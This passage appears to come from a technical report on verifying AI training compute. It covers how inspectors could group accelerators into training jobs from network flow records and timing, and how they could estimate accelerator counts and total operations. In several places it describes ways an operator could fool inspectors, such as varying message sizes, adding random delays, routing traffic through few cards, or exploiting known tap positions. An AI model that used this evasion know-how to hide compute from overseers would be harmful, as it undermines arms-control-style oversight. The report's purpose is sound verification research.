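A block model designed for training traffic could replace the random edges with the patterns that training software produces, such as closed rings and regular grids with equal volumes on matching edges. Under this model, an arc of 32 accelerators would not count as a complete job because it has two loose ends. Two closed rings joined by an edge with little traffic would fit well as two jobs and a stray transfer. The model would have to tolerate missing records, since one lost edge opens a ring. It would also need to include trees, all-to-alls and any new communication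 method that engineers adopt. An operator could choose an unusual pattern to make it fail.

### Tests on cloud traffic

*NetSlicer* compared several grouping methods on three production data centres with 40, 58 and 85 known applications. The records covered between 2,500 and 4,600 machines and showed which ones had opened connections to each other, but not how many bytes they sent. Modularity performed worst. NetSlicer's own method did best in two of the data centres, and a variant of it did best in the third. *NetSlicer* also reports that standard block models performed poorly in early trials, but gives no scores.

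NetSlicer first merges machines with similar sets of partners, then merges the resulting groups if the connections between them are strong enough. The first step suits web applications, where many identical servers use the same database. It would merge nothing in a ring of more than four accelerators, because any two members share at most one of their two partners. Their similarity is therefore at most 0.5, below the 0.6 that NetSlicer requires.

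In *Analyzing the Communication Clusters in Datacenters*, Foerster, Marette and colleagues used byte counts from three Facebook clusters over 150 minutes. They kept the heaviest sender–receiver pairs in each time window and looked for sets of senders that exchanged data with the same receivers. In the web-server cluster, the resulting groups of racks carried more than 80 per cent of the traffic and remained stable throughout. The results were much worse for the cluster running Hadoop, a system for large batch computations. Its racks all fell into one big group, and the traffic between individual servers had no clear groups.

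Some tests of this method kept only the heaviest 30 per cent of the pairs that exchanged data, which would cause trouble with training jobs. In the 512-accelerator job, ring transfers make up 36 per cent of the large entries in the flow matrix and are heavier than the pipeline transfers. Once the collector had discarded the tiny control messages, the 30 per cent rule would remove every pipeline edge and break the job into 64 rings of eight.

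The method also measures precision, the share of possible sender–receiver pairs in a group that actually exchange data. The groups in the web cluster scored at least 90 per cent. On one rail of the 512-accelerator job, the correct group of 64 would score about 4 per cent.

Cloud companies have built other tools that group machines by function. *CloudCluster* (Panda, Amjad and colleagues, 2022) uses the traffic between virtual machines to work out the structure of a cloud service. In *Securing Public Clouds using Dynamic Communication Graphs*, Mani, Hsieh and colleagues at Microsoft built communication graphs from regular summaries of every flow into or out of each virtual machine. The cloud provider can collect these summaries without the customer's involvement and with little effect on the customer's work.

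*Securing Public Cloud Networks with Efficient Role-based Micro-Segmentation* (Mani, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) describes a later Microsoft system that infers each machine's role from flow logs. Operators can then allow traffic only between roles that need to communicate, which limits how far an attacker can spread. In a real deployment, the system inferred roles much more accurately than existing algorithms. It also processed data up to 21.5 times as cost-efficiently as Apache Flink, a widely used program for analysing data streams.

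These systems show that large clouds can routinely build and analyse communication graphs, but a role is different from a job. Accelerators that hold the first pipeline stage in two unrelated jobs have the same role, while those that hold the first and last stages of one job have different roles. The NetSlicer and Facebook results also come from ordinary servers. LLMPrism was tested on training jobs, but the test ignored edge weights, so it doesn't show how well weights would separate those jobs.

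## Grouping endpoints by timing and flow size

The timing of transfers can resolve ambiguities in a flow matrix, such as whether eight disconnected groups on the same 64 servers are one job of 512 accelerators or two jobs of 256. It can also help an inspector who knows only how many bytes each network card sent each second, not where they went.

### Why the members of a job keep time

Accelerators in a coupled group share a rhythm because none can get far ahead of the others. Suppose eight accelerators each train a copy of a model. Seven finish computing their gradients after 29 seconds, but the eighth is overheating and takes 31. The all-reduce needs gradients from all eight, so the other seven wait two seconds before they all start the next step together.

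*Holmes* (Yao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a Tencent system that traces slow training steps to faulty hardware, and notes that a delay can spread from one collective to the next. In the 512-accelerator job, a slow accelerator holds up its server through tensor parallelism, its neighbouring stages through the pipeline and the other copies of the model through the all-reduce. The whole job soon runs late by the same amount.

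The rhythm appears as a row of peaks on a graph of a network card's throughput. Liu and colleagues show a 15-minute record from a typical training container, in which the cards are almost idle between peaks of up to 15 gigabits a second. The real peaks were much higher, because the counters report only the average for each second. At 200 gigabits a second, the slower of the platform's two card speeds, a burst of about 75 milliseconds would give a reading of 15.

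Some jobs have a more complicated rhythm than one burst per step. Ding and Kataria (2026), in *Opus*, measured jobs on the Perlmutter supercomputer that stored only a slice of the model on each accelerator. All-gathers ran during the forward pass to fetch the next layer's parameters. Reduce-scatters ran later in the step to add up the gradients and leave each accelerator with one slice of the total. In a small test with Llama 3 8B, the quiet periods before the reduce-scatters averaged about a second, so a long gap doesn't always mark the end of a step. Accelerators exchange data even more often in mixture-of-experts training. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) counts 116 exchanges of tokens in one forward pass of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, two for each of 58 layers.

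These patterns still repeat from step to step, and the groups stay the same. *ACOS* (2026), a design for optical networks, relies on this and notes that it also holds for expert parallelism in widely used training software.

### How LLMPrism labels traffic

LLMPrism first finds jobs from connected components and server lists. A second algorithm then works out whether each pair of accelerators in a job exchanges pipeline or data-parallel traffic:

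1. List the flows between the two accelerators in order, and calculate the time from the start of each flow to the start of the next.
2. Look for abrupt changes in these intervals, and treat them as the boundaries between training steps.
3. Count how many different flow sizes occur in each step, and take the most common count across the steps.
4. If that count is one, label the pair as pipeline. Otherwise, label it as data-parallel.
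5. Join all the data-parallel pairs into connected groups. If both members of a pipeline pair are in the same group, change the pair's label to data-parallel.

Step 2 uses Bayesian online changepoint detection, which tracks a run length, r, the number of intervals since the last change. With each new interval, r either grows by one or returns to zero. The algorithm calculates the probability of a return to zero and marks a boundary if that probability exceeds 0.95. For example, a pair might exchange a pipeline message every 0.4 seconds, then nothing for three seconds while the job combines its gradients. The three-second interval fits the previous run badly, so the algorithm starts a new step there.

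Flow sizes differ because of how the software divides the work. In the 512-accelerator job, each pipeline message is always 84 megabytes if it carries the results for one piece of text. Gradients are larger in total, and the software usually splits them into flows of several sizes. Lost packets and gaps in the records can create spurious sizes, so the algorithm uses the most common count across steps.

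In the test that Jiang and colleagues ran on five 1,024-accelerator jobs, the average share of correct labels rose with the length of the records, and the correction removed the remaining errors:

| Length of records | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96.00% | 100% |
| 3 minutes | 97.93% | 100% |
| 5 minutes | 98.03% | 100% |
| 10 minutes | 99.61% | 100% |

All the errors were data-parallel pairs that the algorithm had labelled as pipeline. Short records make such errors more likely because they contain few steps. If a step takes 30 seconds, a one-minute record contains only two counts per pair, too few for the most common count to be reliable.

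The correction can repair one mislabelled edge in a ring of eight, because the other seven edges still connect all eight accelerators. Two mislabelled edges split the ring into two arcs, so neither edge lies within a group and the correction can't repair them. If 4 per cent of the 960 pairs in the 512-accelerator job were mislabelled and the errors fell at random among the data-parallel pairs, about seven of the 64 rings would have at least two errors. The perfect scores suggest that the groups in the tests had more connections than a ring, or that the errors were spread out.

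The opposite mistake would do more harm. If the algorithm labelled one pipeline pair as data-parallel, it would merge two stages into one group and then relabel the other seven pipeline pairs between them. Jiang and colleagues found no such errors in the first pass. An operator could deliberately cause such an error by varying the sizes of a single pair's messages.

Measuring flow sizes also requires detailed records. An 84-megabyte message has about 20,000 packets, so a switch that samples one in 10,000 would collect about two, too few to measure the message's size. In the multi-plane clusters that Araujo and colleagues describe, each connection spreads its packets over several ports. An observer who watched one port would see only part of each message, and identical messages might appear to have different sizes.

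After labelling the pairs, LLMPrism applies changepoint detection again, to each accelerator's data-parallel flows, and takes the end of each cluster of flows as the end of a step. On a 1,024-accelerator job, the resulting timeline differed by at most 0.3 per cent from logs recorded inside the training software. The method assumes every step ends with data-parallel traffic. Some jobs in the labelling test used DeepSpeed-ZeRO, which can spread this traffic through the step, but Jiang and colleagues do not report separate results for them.

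The labels and timelines don't change which accelerators LLMPrism assigns to a job. The timelines are probably more useful to an inspector than the labels, because the inspector can use them to compare the rhythms of groups that exchange no visible traffic.

### Grouping cards from byte counts alone

SkeletonHunter, the fault-finding system that Liu and colleagues built for Alibaba, needs much less data. It uses the number of bytes that each network card handles per second, without source or destination addresses. Cards that do the same work in different copies of the model have similar bursts of traffic, so the system looks for these similarities to identify them.

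The system describes each card's bursts with a short-time Fourier transform, which measures how strongly the throughput rises and falls at each frequency during a short stretch of time. If xₙ is the throughput in second n, and w is a function that is zero outside a short window, then

X(m, f) = Σ xₙ w(n − m) e^(−2πifn), summed over all n.

The magnitude of X(m, f) is the strength of frequency f around time m. A job with 30-second steps has a peak at 1/30 of a cycle per second and usually has others at multiples of that frequency. Liu and colleagues also tried an ordinary Fourier transform and wavelets, but chose this method because it captures changes over time with the least computation.

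Hierarchical clustering then puts cards with similar results in the same group. The algorithm seeks groups of equal size by minimising

σ² = (1/k) Σ (|cᵢ| − c̄)²,

where k is the number of groups, |cᵢ| is the number of cards in group i and c̄ is the average. There are two further constraints. The average group size, rounded to a whole number, must divide the total number of cards, and no group may contain two cards from the same server.

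The 512-accelerator job should be divided into 64 groups of eight. Each group contains the cards for one tensor-parallel position and one pipeline stage, across the eight copies of the model. The group size gives the number of copies, and the number of groups, 512/8 = 64, is the number of tensor-parallel positions multiplied by the number of pipeline stages. To separate these two factors, the system compares burst timing. Each burst occurs slightly earlier on cards in the first stage than on those in the second, and so on down the pipeline.

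The constraints rule out some group sizes, but equal groups of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 cards would all satisfy them here, so the analyst has to use the burst patterns to identify the right size. One-second averages may hide the order of the stages if the delay between them is much shorter than a second.

SkeletonHunter starts with a list of the cards in each task, so it recovers the structure inside a known job boundary. An inspector would have to guess the boundary first. The divisibility rule could catch some wrong guesses. If the inspector added one unrelated card to the job, the total would be 513, which doesn't divide into groups of eight. But two identical 512-accelerator jobs grouped together would pass every test as one job with 16 copies of the model.

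The system's published scores measure how well it detected network failures. Of its alarms, 98.2 per cent were real (precision), and it found 99.3 per cent of real failures (recall). Liu and colleagues give no score for the grouping. A wrong group might make the system test a few unnecessary connections or omit some useful ones, which could have little effect on either figure. The researchers warn that the inferred structure may be wrong when customers are debugging software or using unusual forms of parallelism.

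### Measured groups in 2,048-accelerator runs

Jia, Das and colleagues (2026), in *NIXT*, provide a way to check these assumptions about training traffic. They analysed logs from NVIDIA's NCCL library while it trained two Nemotron-4 models on 2,048 H100s. NCCL calls a set of accelerators that perform collectives together a communicator. The larger model, with 340 billion parameters, used eight-way tensor parallelism and eight pipeline stages, which leaves 32 copies of the model. Its main communicators were:

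| Accelerators | Servers | Main use | Visible on the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | Tensor parallelism | No |
| 32 | 32 | Data parallelism | Yes |
| 256 | 32 | All-reduces among part of the model's accelerators | Partly |
| 2,048 | 256 | Small messages that coordinate the whole job | Partly |

The data-parallel groups fit SkeletonHunter's rules, with one accelerator on each of 32 servers. The groups for the smaller, 15-billion-parameter model don't fit. That job used two-way tensor parallelism, so it had two data-parallel groups of 1,024 accelerators, each with four accelerators in every server. A limit of one accelerator per server would cap each group at 256, and SkeletonHunter would infer at most 256 copies of the model instead of 1,024.

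The logs partly support LLMPrism's use of flow sizes. A few message sizes accounted for most of the operations in each type of communicator, and the same sizes recurred throughout the run. In the 15-billion-parameter job, however, the main data-parallel operations used only one or two sizes each. A data-parallel pair with a single flow size would look like a pipeline pair, which may explain some of LLMPrism's early errors. Comparing message sizes with flow sizes is inexact, because one NCCL message can become several flows on the network.

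Message sizes were also steadier than transfer speeds. For the larger model's main all-gather on the network, the standard deviation of the speed was 17 per cent of the average during training and 8 per cent when the same operation ran alone. Speeds were low for the first 25 seconds and settled after about 70 seconds. An inspector should therefore rely more on the size of a transfer than on its duration, and give less weight to data from the start of a job.

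The coordination messages involve all 2,048 accelerators at once, so their timing could help connect rails that otherwise look separate. A byte threshold would probably discard these messages.

The measurements differ from those of Li and colleagues, who found that tensor parallelism accounted for more than 99 per cent of the bytes. In the larger Nemotron job, 70 per cent of the recorded bytes belonged to communicators with one accelerator per server, so they had to cross the network. The logging tool sampled the collectives, and the totals exclude pipeline transfers, so neither figure reliably estimates how much a tap would miss in other jobs. Jia and colleagues also recorded the traffic inside the training software, where group memberships were already known.

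### Recognising programs on supercomputers

Researchers used message patterns to identify programs before large language models existed. Whalen, Engle and colleagues (2012), in *Network-Theoretic Classification of Parallel Computation Patterns*, wanted to detect unusual activity on supercomputers. They used 328 logs of more than a dozen scientific programs, recorded for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which listed the messages that each process sent through MPI, the standard message-passing library for supercomputers. They tested different methods of determining whether two logs came from the same program.

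| Method | Same program, correctly matched | Different programs, wrongly matched | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for one communication graph inside the other | 26.6% | 0% | 18 minutes |
| Compare how often small patterns of three processes occur | 51–57% | 4–8% | Hours |
| Compare how often small patterns of four processes occur | 78–79% | 2% | Days |
| Compare how often each process uses each type of MPI call | 92.3% | 0.5% | Under 2 minutes |

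Exact graph matching did badly because the same program can produce different graphs with different data or settings. The best method largely ignored who communicated with whom and compared the names of the operations. A network tap doesn't record those names, so an inspector could not use that method directly.

A second study, *Multiclass Classification of Distributed Memory Parallel Computations* (Whalen, Peisert and Bishop, 2012), used 1,681 logs from 29 programs. Its classifiers matched individual MPI calls to programs, using features such as message size, sender and receiver. On F1, which combines precision and recall, a simple Bayesian classifier scored 80.7 per cent, a version that allowed for links between features scored 88.1, and a random forest (a collection of decision trees) scored 88.3. Calls from the same run could appear in both the training and test data, which may have raised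 the scores. Most mistakes were between programs that did similar mathematics or shared a library.

These results suggest that message records can reveal what kind of program a job is running. But the researchers already knew which processes belonged to each run, and their logs came from inside the software. Neither study used the order of the messages, because recording it would have slowed production systems too much. The earlier paper left for later work the problem of making the method resistant to deliberate deception.

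### Two jobs with equal step times

Researchers often train several versions of a model with slightly different settings, so a data centre could have many jobs with the same step time and therefore the same burst frequencies. A method that compared only the magnitudes of the Fourier transform, which Liu and colleagues plot in their example, could not tell these jobs apart.

Comparing the exact times of the bursts helps, but unrelated jobs can still look synchronised in a short record. Suppose 100 unrelated jobs all have 30-second steps, and the inspector treats two jobs as synchronised if their bursts occur within a second of each other. Any two jobs have a 2/30 chance of passing this test, so each job would appear to match about seven others.

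A longer record distinguishes two independent jobs from two parts of one coupled job. Let D(n) be the difference between the times at which two groups finish their nth step. If the groups belong to the same coupled job, D(n) stays within narrow limits because each group has to wait for the other. If they are independent, their random delays accumulate. When each group's step time has a standard deviation of s seconds, D(n) typically grows to about s√(2n), even if both groups have the same average step time.

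Yao and colleagues recorded a 4,096-accelerator job whose steps averaged 8.4 seconds and ranged from about 8.2 to 9.5. If the standard deviation of step time, s, were 0.2 seconds, two independent jobs like this would typically drift about 9 seconds apart after 1,000 steps (2.3 hours), which is more than a full step. A small difference in average speed would separate them sooner.

LLMPrism's server lists would merge two 256-accelerator jobs that share 64 servers, but this test could separate them. If all eight rail groups stay synchronized for hours, they probably belong to one job. If the groups on positions 1 to 4 stay synchronized with each other while those on positions 5 to 8 gradually drift out of sync with them, there are two jobs.

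An operator could try to disguise one job as two by delaying the traffic from positions 5 to 8 by a random time of up to two seconds. The timing difference between the two halves would vary from step to step, but it would not keep growing, because the halves would still depend on each other's results. The delays would also slow the whole job. The test would miss a run whose parts synchronise only every few hours. An operator could also make two independent jobs look like one by having each wait for the other at every step.

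### Jobs with irregular steps

Real training jobs are less regular than the examples above. Yao and colleagues monitored jobs of 352 to 8,192 accelerators on Tencent's production cluster for three months. They called a step irregular if it took at least 10 per cent longer than the recent average. In one month-long job on 3,072 accelerators, 778 of 6,646 steps a day were irregular on average, or about 12 per cent. With 8,192 accelerators the share was 17 per cent, nearly three times as high as with 352. Some steps took more than twice as long as normal.

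Irregular steps make it harder to recognise a job by a fixed frequency. In one case, a job's speed fell by about 17 per cent over 15 minutes, which would have moved its main frequency by a similar amount. A short-time Fourier transform can track this change. Changepoint detection also works when steps vary in length, but a network fault that halted traffic for several seconds could create a false boundary within a step.

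The irregularities can help with grouping, because a slow step delays every member of a coupled group but does not necessarily affect other jobs. If irregular steps occurred at random and made up 12 per cent of the steps in each of two jobs, the chance that both jobs had the same sequence of normal and irregular steps over 100 steps would be about one in 20 billion. The 3,072-accelerator job took about 22 minutes to complete 100 steps.

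The true chance is higher because the same disturbances can affect unrelated jobs. Yao and colleagues found that jobs sharing switches can slow each other down periodically. The 17 per cent fall in speed occurred because a new version of the company's own network monitor was scanning NCCL's ports too often and taking processor time from the training job. Monitoring software installed on every server could delay many jobs at once and make them look related. An inspector would need to discount delays that also occurred in clearly separate jobs.

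### Mixture-of-experts inference

Inference can also produce coupled groups. When a mixture-of-experts model answers users, its accelerators exchange tokens at every layer. Yuan and colleagues note that a delay in any exchange may hold up the operations that follow. Grouping by timing could therefore identify the accelerators that serve one copy of the model, but they would be running inference, not training.

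Exchanges repeat much faster in inference than in training. A model with 58 mixture-of-experts layers needs 116 exchanges to generate each token. At 20 tokens a second for each user, that is one exchange about every 0.4 milliseconds. SkeletonHunter's once-a-second readings can't reveal any cycle shorter than two seconds, so they would show a fairly steady flow.

The slower changes in that flow would mostly follow user demand. If a company runs 50 separate copies of a model and divides requests evenly among them, traffic to all 50 will rise and fall together. An inspector who grouped cards by the similarity of their byte counts could mistake the 50 copies for one large job. Precise timestamps would help, because nothing synchronizes token generation across the copies.

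LLMPrism's labels would be misleading here. The amount of data each pair exchanges depends on which experts the tokens are routed to, so most pairs would have many flow sizes and the algorithm would label them data-parallel. LLMPrism has no label for expert parallelism, and Jiang and colleagues name only one model family in their tests, Meta's LLaMA.

Even the type of collective may not distinguish inference from training. *INC-MoE* (2026) describes inference software that replaces the usual all-to-alls with all-gathers and reduce-scatters, which many training jobs use to share parameters and gradients. Every accelerator receives every token, including those its experts won't process. With 64 experts on four accelerators and eight experts per token, this sends only about 9 per cent more data than an ideal all-to-all, so an operator could adopt it for ordinary engineering reasons. Other designs,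 such as the one in *One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink* (2026), keep the exchanges on fast local links, where switches in the scale-out network can't record them.

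## Estimating how many accelerators a job uses

An inspector can count the endpoints after grouping them, but the count may differ from the number of accelerators that did the training. Suppose an operator reserves 65 servers with eight accelerators each for a job and keeps one server as a spare. The job then has 520 accelerators allocated, of which 512 are computing. If the collector misses 12 of their network cards, the inspector sees 500 endpoints. The number of operations performed also depends on how fast the 512 accelerators worked and for how long.

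### Counting network cards

The simplest estimate is the number of endpoints multiplied by the number of accelerators per network card. There is usually one accelerator per card, as on the Alibaba platform that Liu and colleagues describe. But if two accelerators share each card, 256 endpoints mean 512 accelerators, so the inspector has to check the server's design.

An idle spare server sends no gradients, so counting endpoints with heavy traffic gives the number of accelerators computing, not the number allocated. If the spare replaces a failed server at noon, a graph of the whole day's traffic includes both servers and shows 520 endpoints, although only 512 accelerators ever worked at once. Counting endpoints separately in each short window avoids this overcount.

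An accelerator may be idle even when the network card next to it is busy. Because NCCL can use another accelerator's card, a job on four accelerators in a server might keep more than four cards busy.

Undercounting can produce a much larger error. A ring that passes through eight racks of 72 accelerators could enter and leave each rack through a single network card, with data moving between accelerators inside the rack over local links. The inspector would see eight endpoints for 576 accelerators. NCCL normally spreads the traffic over many cards because using one would be slow, but an operator hiding a job's size might accept the delay.

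The inspector can therefore report a range. The lower bound is the number of accelerators served by the active cards, provided that each of those accelerators is working on the job. The upper bound is the number of accelerators in all the scale-up domains where the job appears.

| Cards with training traffic | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 500 cards in 64 servers of eight | 500 | 512 |
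| Four cards in each of 64 servers of eight | 256 | 512 |
| One card in each of eight racks of 72 | 8 | 576 |

In the second row, the upper bound falls to 256 if timing evidence shows that the other half of each server works on a different job. None of these upper bounds covers servers that the collector missed completely.

Taps above the rack give a wider range of possible accelerator counts. Zabreyko and colleagues point out that a data-parallel ring sends one flow into a rack and one flow out, however many of its members are inside. A tap between racks would therefore record the same pattern whether the job used two accelerators in each rack or all of them.

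### Why traffic volume does not give the number

In a ring all-reduce, N members divide S bytes of gradients into N pieces. They pass the pieces round the ring for N − 1 steps to add them up and another N − 1 to distribute the totals. Each member therefore sends

2(N − 1) × S/N = 2(N − 1)/N × S bytes.

Each accelerator sends 1.75S in a ring of eight and 1.998S in a ring of 1,024, so a ring with 128 times as many accelerators increases the data each one sends by only 14 per cent. *What is the busBW in nccl-tests?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, explains that the company's test program multiplies the measured speed of an all-reduce by the same factor, 2(N − 1)/N, so that engineers can compare the result with the speed of the hardware.

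An inspector who knew S and the number of bytes each member sends, v, could in principle calculate the number of members as N = 2S/(2S − v). But for a ring of 1,024 members, measuring v 0.1 per cent too low would give 506 members, and measuring it 0.1 per cent too high would give a negative number. Packet sampling alone can add an error of about 8 per cent.

The inspector usually doesn't know S either. If each member sends 448 megabytes, the ring could have two members with 448 megabytes of gradients, eight with 256 megabytes, or 1,024 with about 224 megabytes.

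Even an exact value of N would give only the size of one ring, not the whole job. Jia and colleagues ran two jobs on 2,048 accelerators each. The data-parallel groups had 32 members for the larger model and 1,024 for the smaller, but the main network operations were between 13 and 27 megabytes in both jobs. They also ran the smaller model on 16 to 2,048 accelerators and found that the typical speed of its large collectives hardly changed.

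Jobs send much less over the network if they first combine gradients inside each scale-up domain. Wang and colleagues calculated the traffic of a trillion-parameter model on 4,096 accelerators in 16 domains of 256. Each data-parallel group had 64 members, 32 in each of two domains. Links inside the domains would carry 98 per cent of the all-reduce traffic, and each member would send about S/32 over the network, compared with almost 2S in an ordinary ring. An inspector who estimated the number of accelerators from network volume alone would greatly underestimate it.

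### Steps, pieces and timing

The number of steps and the size of the pieces do depend on N. For a payload of 256 megabytes:

| Members | Sent by each member | Steps in a ring | Size of each piece in the ring | Steps in a balanced tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 448 MB | 14 | 32 MB | About 6 |
| 64 | 504 MB | 126 | 4 MB | About 12 |
| 512 | 511 MB | 1,022 | 0.5 MB | About 18 |
| 1,024 | 511.5 MB | 2,046 | 0.25 MB | About 20 |

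A flow record that combines the whole transfer into one entry shows neither the steps nor the pieces. Even with the time of every packet, the inspector would have to account for how NCCL divides the data. According to Hu and colleagues, each NCCL channel runs the ring repeatedly on successive parts of its share of the data, and the data moves through buffer slots of 512 kibibytes (about 0.52 megabytes). Large pieces fill these slots whatever the size of the ring. With eight channels and the 256-megabyte payload, pieces would be smaller than a slot only in rings with more than about 60 members.

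Pipelining can hide the steps as well. In NCCL's ring all-reduce, an accelerator finishes one pass before starting the next, which may leave recognisable gaps. In its tree all-reduce, successive passes overlap, so packets from different steps mix on the network. N is also harder to estimate from the tree's step count, because doubling the number of members adds only about two steps. NCCL builds the tree's branches between servers and links the accelerators inside each server in a chain, so the network part of the tree reflects the number of servers.

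In Hu and colleagues' tests, rings were faster for large messages and trees for small ones, so large gradient transfers are more likely to use rings. But operators can choose other methods. *GC3* (2022), a paper on a compiler for collectives, describes an "all pairs" all-reduce that moves as much data as a ring but takes two steps for any number of members. An inspector who counted two steps and assumed a ring would conclude that the job had two accelerators.

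The total time could provide another clue, because every step adds a small delay. *MCCL* (2026) describes training on idle Macs at Skywalker Sound, a film-sound studio. Its model of the time for an all-reduce can be written as

time = 2(N − 1) × h + 2(N − 1)/N × S/B,

where h is the fixed delay per step and B is the network speed. With h at 306 microseconds, the model matched every measurement on 4 to 24 Macs to within 1.9 per cent for payloads of at least 16 megabytes. The fixed delays add up to about 14 milliseconds for 24 machines and would reach 122 milliseconds for 200, so on that network the duration would help reveal N.

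AI networks are much faster. Hu and colleagues give a delay of about 6 microseconds per step for the NCCL protocol used for large messages, so one pass round a ring of 1,024 accelerators would add about 12 milliseconds. If each accelerator had 3.4 gigabytes of gradients and a 400-gigabit link, sending the data would take about 137 milliseconds. The 17 per cent variation in speed that Jia and colleagues measured would change that time by about 23 milliseconds. Averaging many transfers would reduce this noise, but the inspector would still need accurate values for S and B.

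### Parallelism degrees and common job sizes

An inspector who has recovered a job's degrees of tensor, pipeline and data parallelism from timing can multiply them to narrow the range. The product should equal the number of accelerators, as in Jia and colleagues' larger job (8 × 8 × 32 = 2,048).

The rule helps even when one degree is unknown. Suppose the endpoint count gives a range of 480 to 530 accelerators, and each copy of the model uses eight-way tensor parallelism and eight pipeline stages. The total must then be a multiple of 64, and the only such multiple in the range is 512.

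Customers also tend to request certain sizes. Liu and colleagues found that jobs on Alibaba's platform used a limited set, mostly multiples of eight, such as 128, 512 and 1,024. Their chart also labels 720, 1,800 and 2,000, which are not powers of two. If the range were 1,700 to 2,100, the inspector would still have to choose between 1,800, 2,000 and 2,048. Knowing that each copy of the model used 64 accelerators would rule out 1,800 and 2,000, which are not multiples of 64.

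The product is misleading if the inspector misreads or overlooks one of the degrees. In Jia and colleagues' larger job, each accelerator held 12 separate groups of layers, so the eight physical pipeline stages behaved like 96. An inspector who took these for 96 sets of accelerators would estimate 24,576 accelerators instead of 2,048. Overlooking a degree makes the estimate too low. Avesani and colleagues describe systems with a fourth form of parallelism, which often divides each sequence of text among accelerators. If its degree were two and the inspector overlooked it, the estimate would be half the true number.

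Common job sizes are weaker evidence in a treaty inspection than in a commercial cloud, because an operator who knew that inspectors expected 512 or 1,024 accelerators could use 904. The inspector can use common sizes to choose a best estimate within the bounds, but shouldn't use them to narrow the bounds.

Some jobs change size while they run. *MCCL* describes Ray Train, software that lets a job request a range for its number of workers. When a machine leaves, the job restarts from its latest checkpoint on those that remain, and it can expand again when more become available. The researchers had not yet tested this feature with their system. For a job whose size changes, the inspector should add up accelerator-days. A job that used 1,024 accelerators for 10 days and 512 for the next 20 used 20,480 accelerator-days, whereas multiplying its peak size by 30 days would give 30,720.

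### When taps cover only some of the servers

Suppose inspectors tap half the servers in a data centre, chosen at random. An endpoint on an untapped server still appears in the records if it exchanges data with a tapped server, because each record lists both addresses. If an endpoint exchanges data with four other servers, the taps miss it only when all five servers are untapped, which has a probability of (1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about 3 per cent.

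More generally, if the taps cover a share c of the servers and an endpoint has neighbours on d others, the chance of missing it is (1 − c)^(d + 1):

| Other servers the endpoint exchanges data with | 25% of servers tapped | 50% tapped | 90% tapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 25% | 1% |
| 2 | 42% | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 24% | 3.1% | 0.001% |
| 9 | 5.6% | 0.1% | Under 0.001% |

In the 512-accelerator job, accelerators in the six middle pipeline stages have four neighbours on the network, and those in the first and last stages have three. With half the servers tapped, the chance of missing an accelerator is 1/32 in the middle stages and 1/16 in the first and last. The expected number missed is therefore 384/32 + 128/16 = 20, leaving 492. Accelerators are missed in groups of eight, because all eight in a server have neighbours on the same servers. The taps also miss a quarter of the edges,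 which could split the job into pieces.

Counting the neighbours is more accurate than counting only the tapped servers and doubling the result. For this job, doubling would be right on average, but with a typical error of 64 accelerators.

Inspectors can also miss fewer endpoints by moving the taps to a new random half of the servers while the job stays in place. The chance of missing an endpoint with four neighbours both times is about 1 in 1,000.

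These calculations fail when the gaps aren't random, because the same coverage can then give very different counts. Suppose the taps cover one half of the building. If a 512-accelerator job runs entirely in the other half, the inspector sees none of it. If the job is split evenly between the halves, the count depends on how it is divided. With four of the eight pipeline stages in the tapped half, the taps reveal the job's 32 servers there and eight neighbouring servers, for a total of 320 accelerators. With four of the eight copies of the model there instead, the taps reveal 48 servers with 384 accelerators.

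Gaps like this also occur by accident. *SAKURAONE* describes a job that ran across both halves of a cluster, but reports switch counters for only one half. At the job's peak, those switches recorded 45.2 gigabytes a second to and from the servers and 22.9 to and from the spine. Doubling the figures would assume that the job used both halves equally, which can't be confirmed from the counters. In a treaty inspection, an operator who knew where the taps were could create such gaps deliberately, so inspectors would need to choose the positions at random and keep them secret.

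### From accelerators to operations

Once the inspector knows how many accelerators worked and for how long, the total computation is

operations = accelerators × seconds × peak speed × utilisation,

where utilisation is the share of the peak speed that the job achieves. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 teraFLOP/s (trillion operations a second) for the 16-bit numbers common in training. If 1,024 of them work for 30 days at 40 per cent utilisation, the total is

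1,024 × 2,592,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.40 = 1.05 × 10²⁴ operations.

The table changes one input at a time:

| Input | Possible values | Total operations |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 984 to 1,024 | 1.01 to 1.05 × 10²⁴ |
| Duration | 29 to 30 days | 1.02 to 1.05 × 10²⁴ |
| Utilisation | 25 to 50 per cent | 0.66 to 1.31 × 10²⁴ |
| Peak speed | 989 teraFLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, 1,979 with 8-bit | 1.05 to 2.10 × 10²⁴ |

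The first row uses the 4 per cent undercount expected from tapping half the servers. Utilisation has a much larger effect, and flow records don't show it directly. They also don't show the number format, although jobs using 8-bit numbers often reach a smaller share of that format's higher peak speed. An error in the job boundary, such as counting each of the eight rails as a job, could outweigh all of these.

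The inspector also has to identify the type of chip. *MCCL* estimates that 200 of the studio's Macs are about as powerful as 35 of NVIDIA's older A100 accelerators, so 200 endpoints there have far less computing power than 200 H100s.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a proposal for verifying rules on AI training, avoids estimating utilisation by assuming that every chip runs at full speed. A run of H operations that lasts T days then needs at least H/(aT) chips, where a is the number of operations one chip can perform in a day. Rounding the H100's speed to 10¹⁵ operations a second, Shavit calculates that ten H100s could repeat the training of GPT-3 in a year. At 40 per cent utilisation, the same run would need about 25 H100s to finish in a year.

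For 10²⁴ operations in 30 days, Shavit's formula gives a minimum of 386 H100s, while 40 per cent utilisation gives about 975. An inspector deciding which jobs to examine should use the lower number, because a very efficient operator could need fewer chips. The minimum assumes full utilisation, and using that assumption to estimate how many operations an actual run performed would usually give too high a total.

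The other way to estimate computation is to count the operations that the model and its data require. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose AI models include both a hardware-based and an architecture-based approach. The research group Epoch AI explains in *Estimation* how it fills in its database of AI models. It prefers to count operations when it has enough information, because hardware-based estimates usually require more assumptions.

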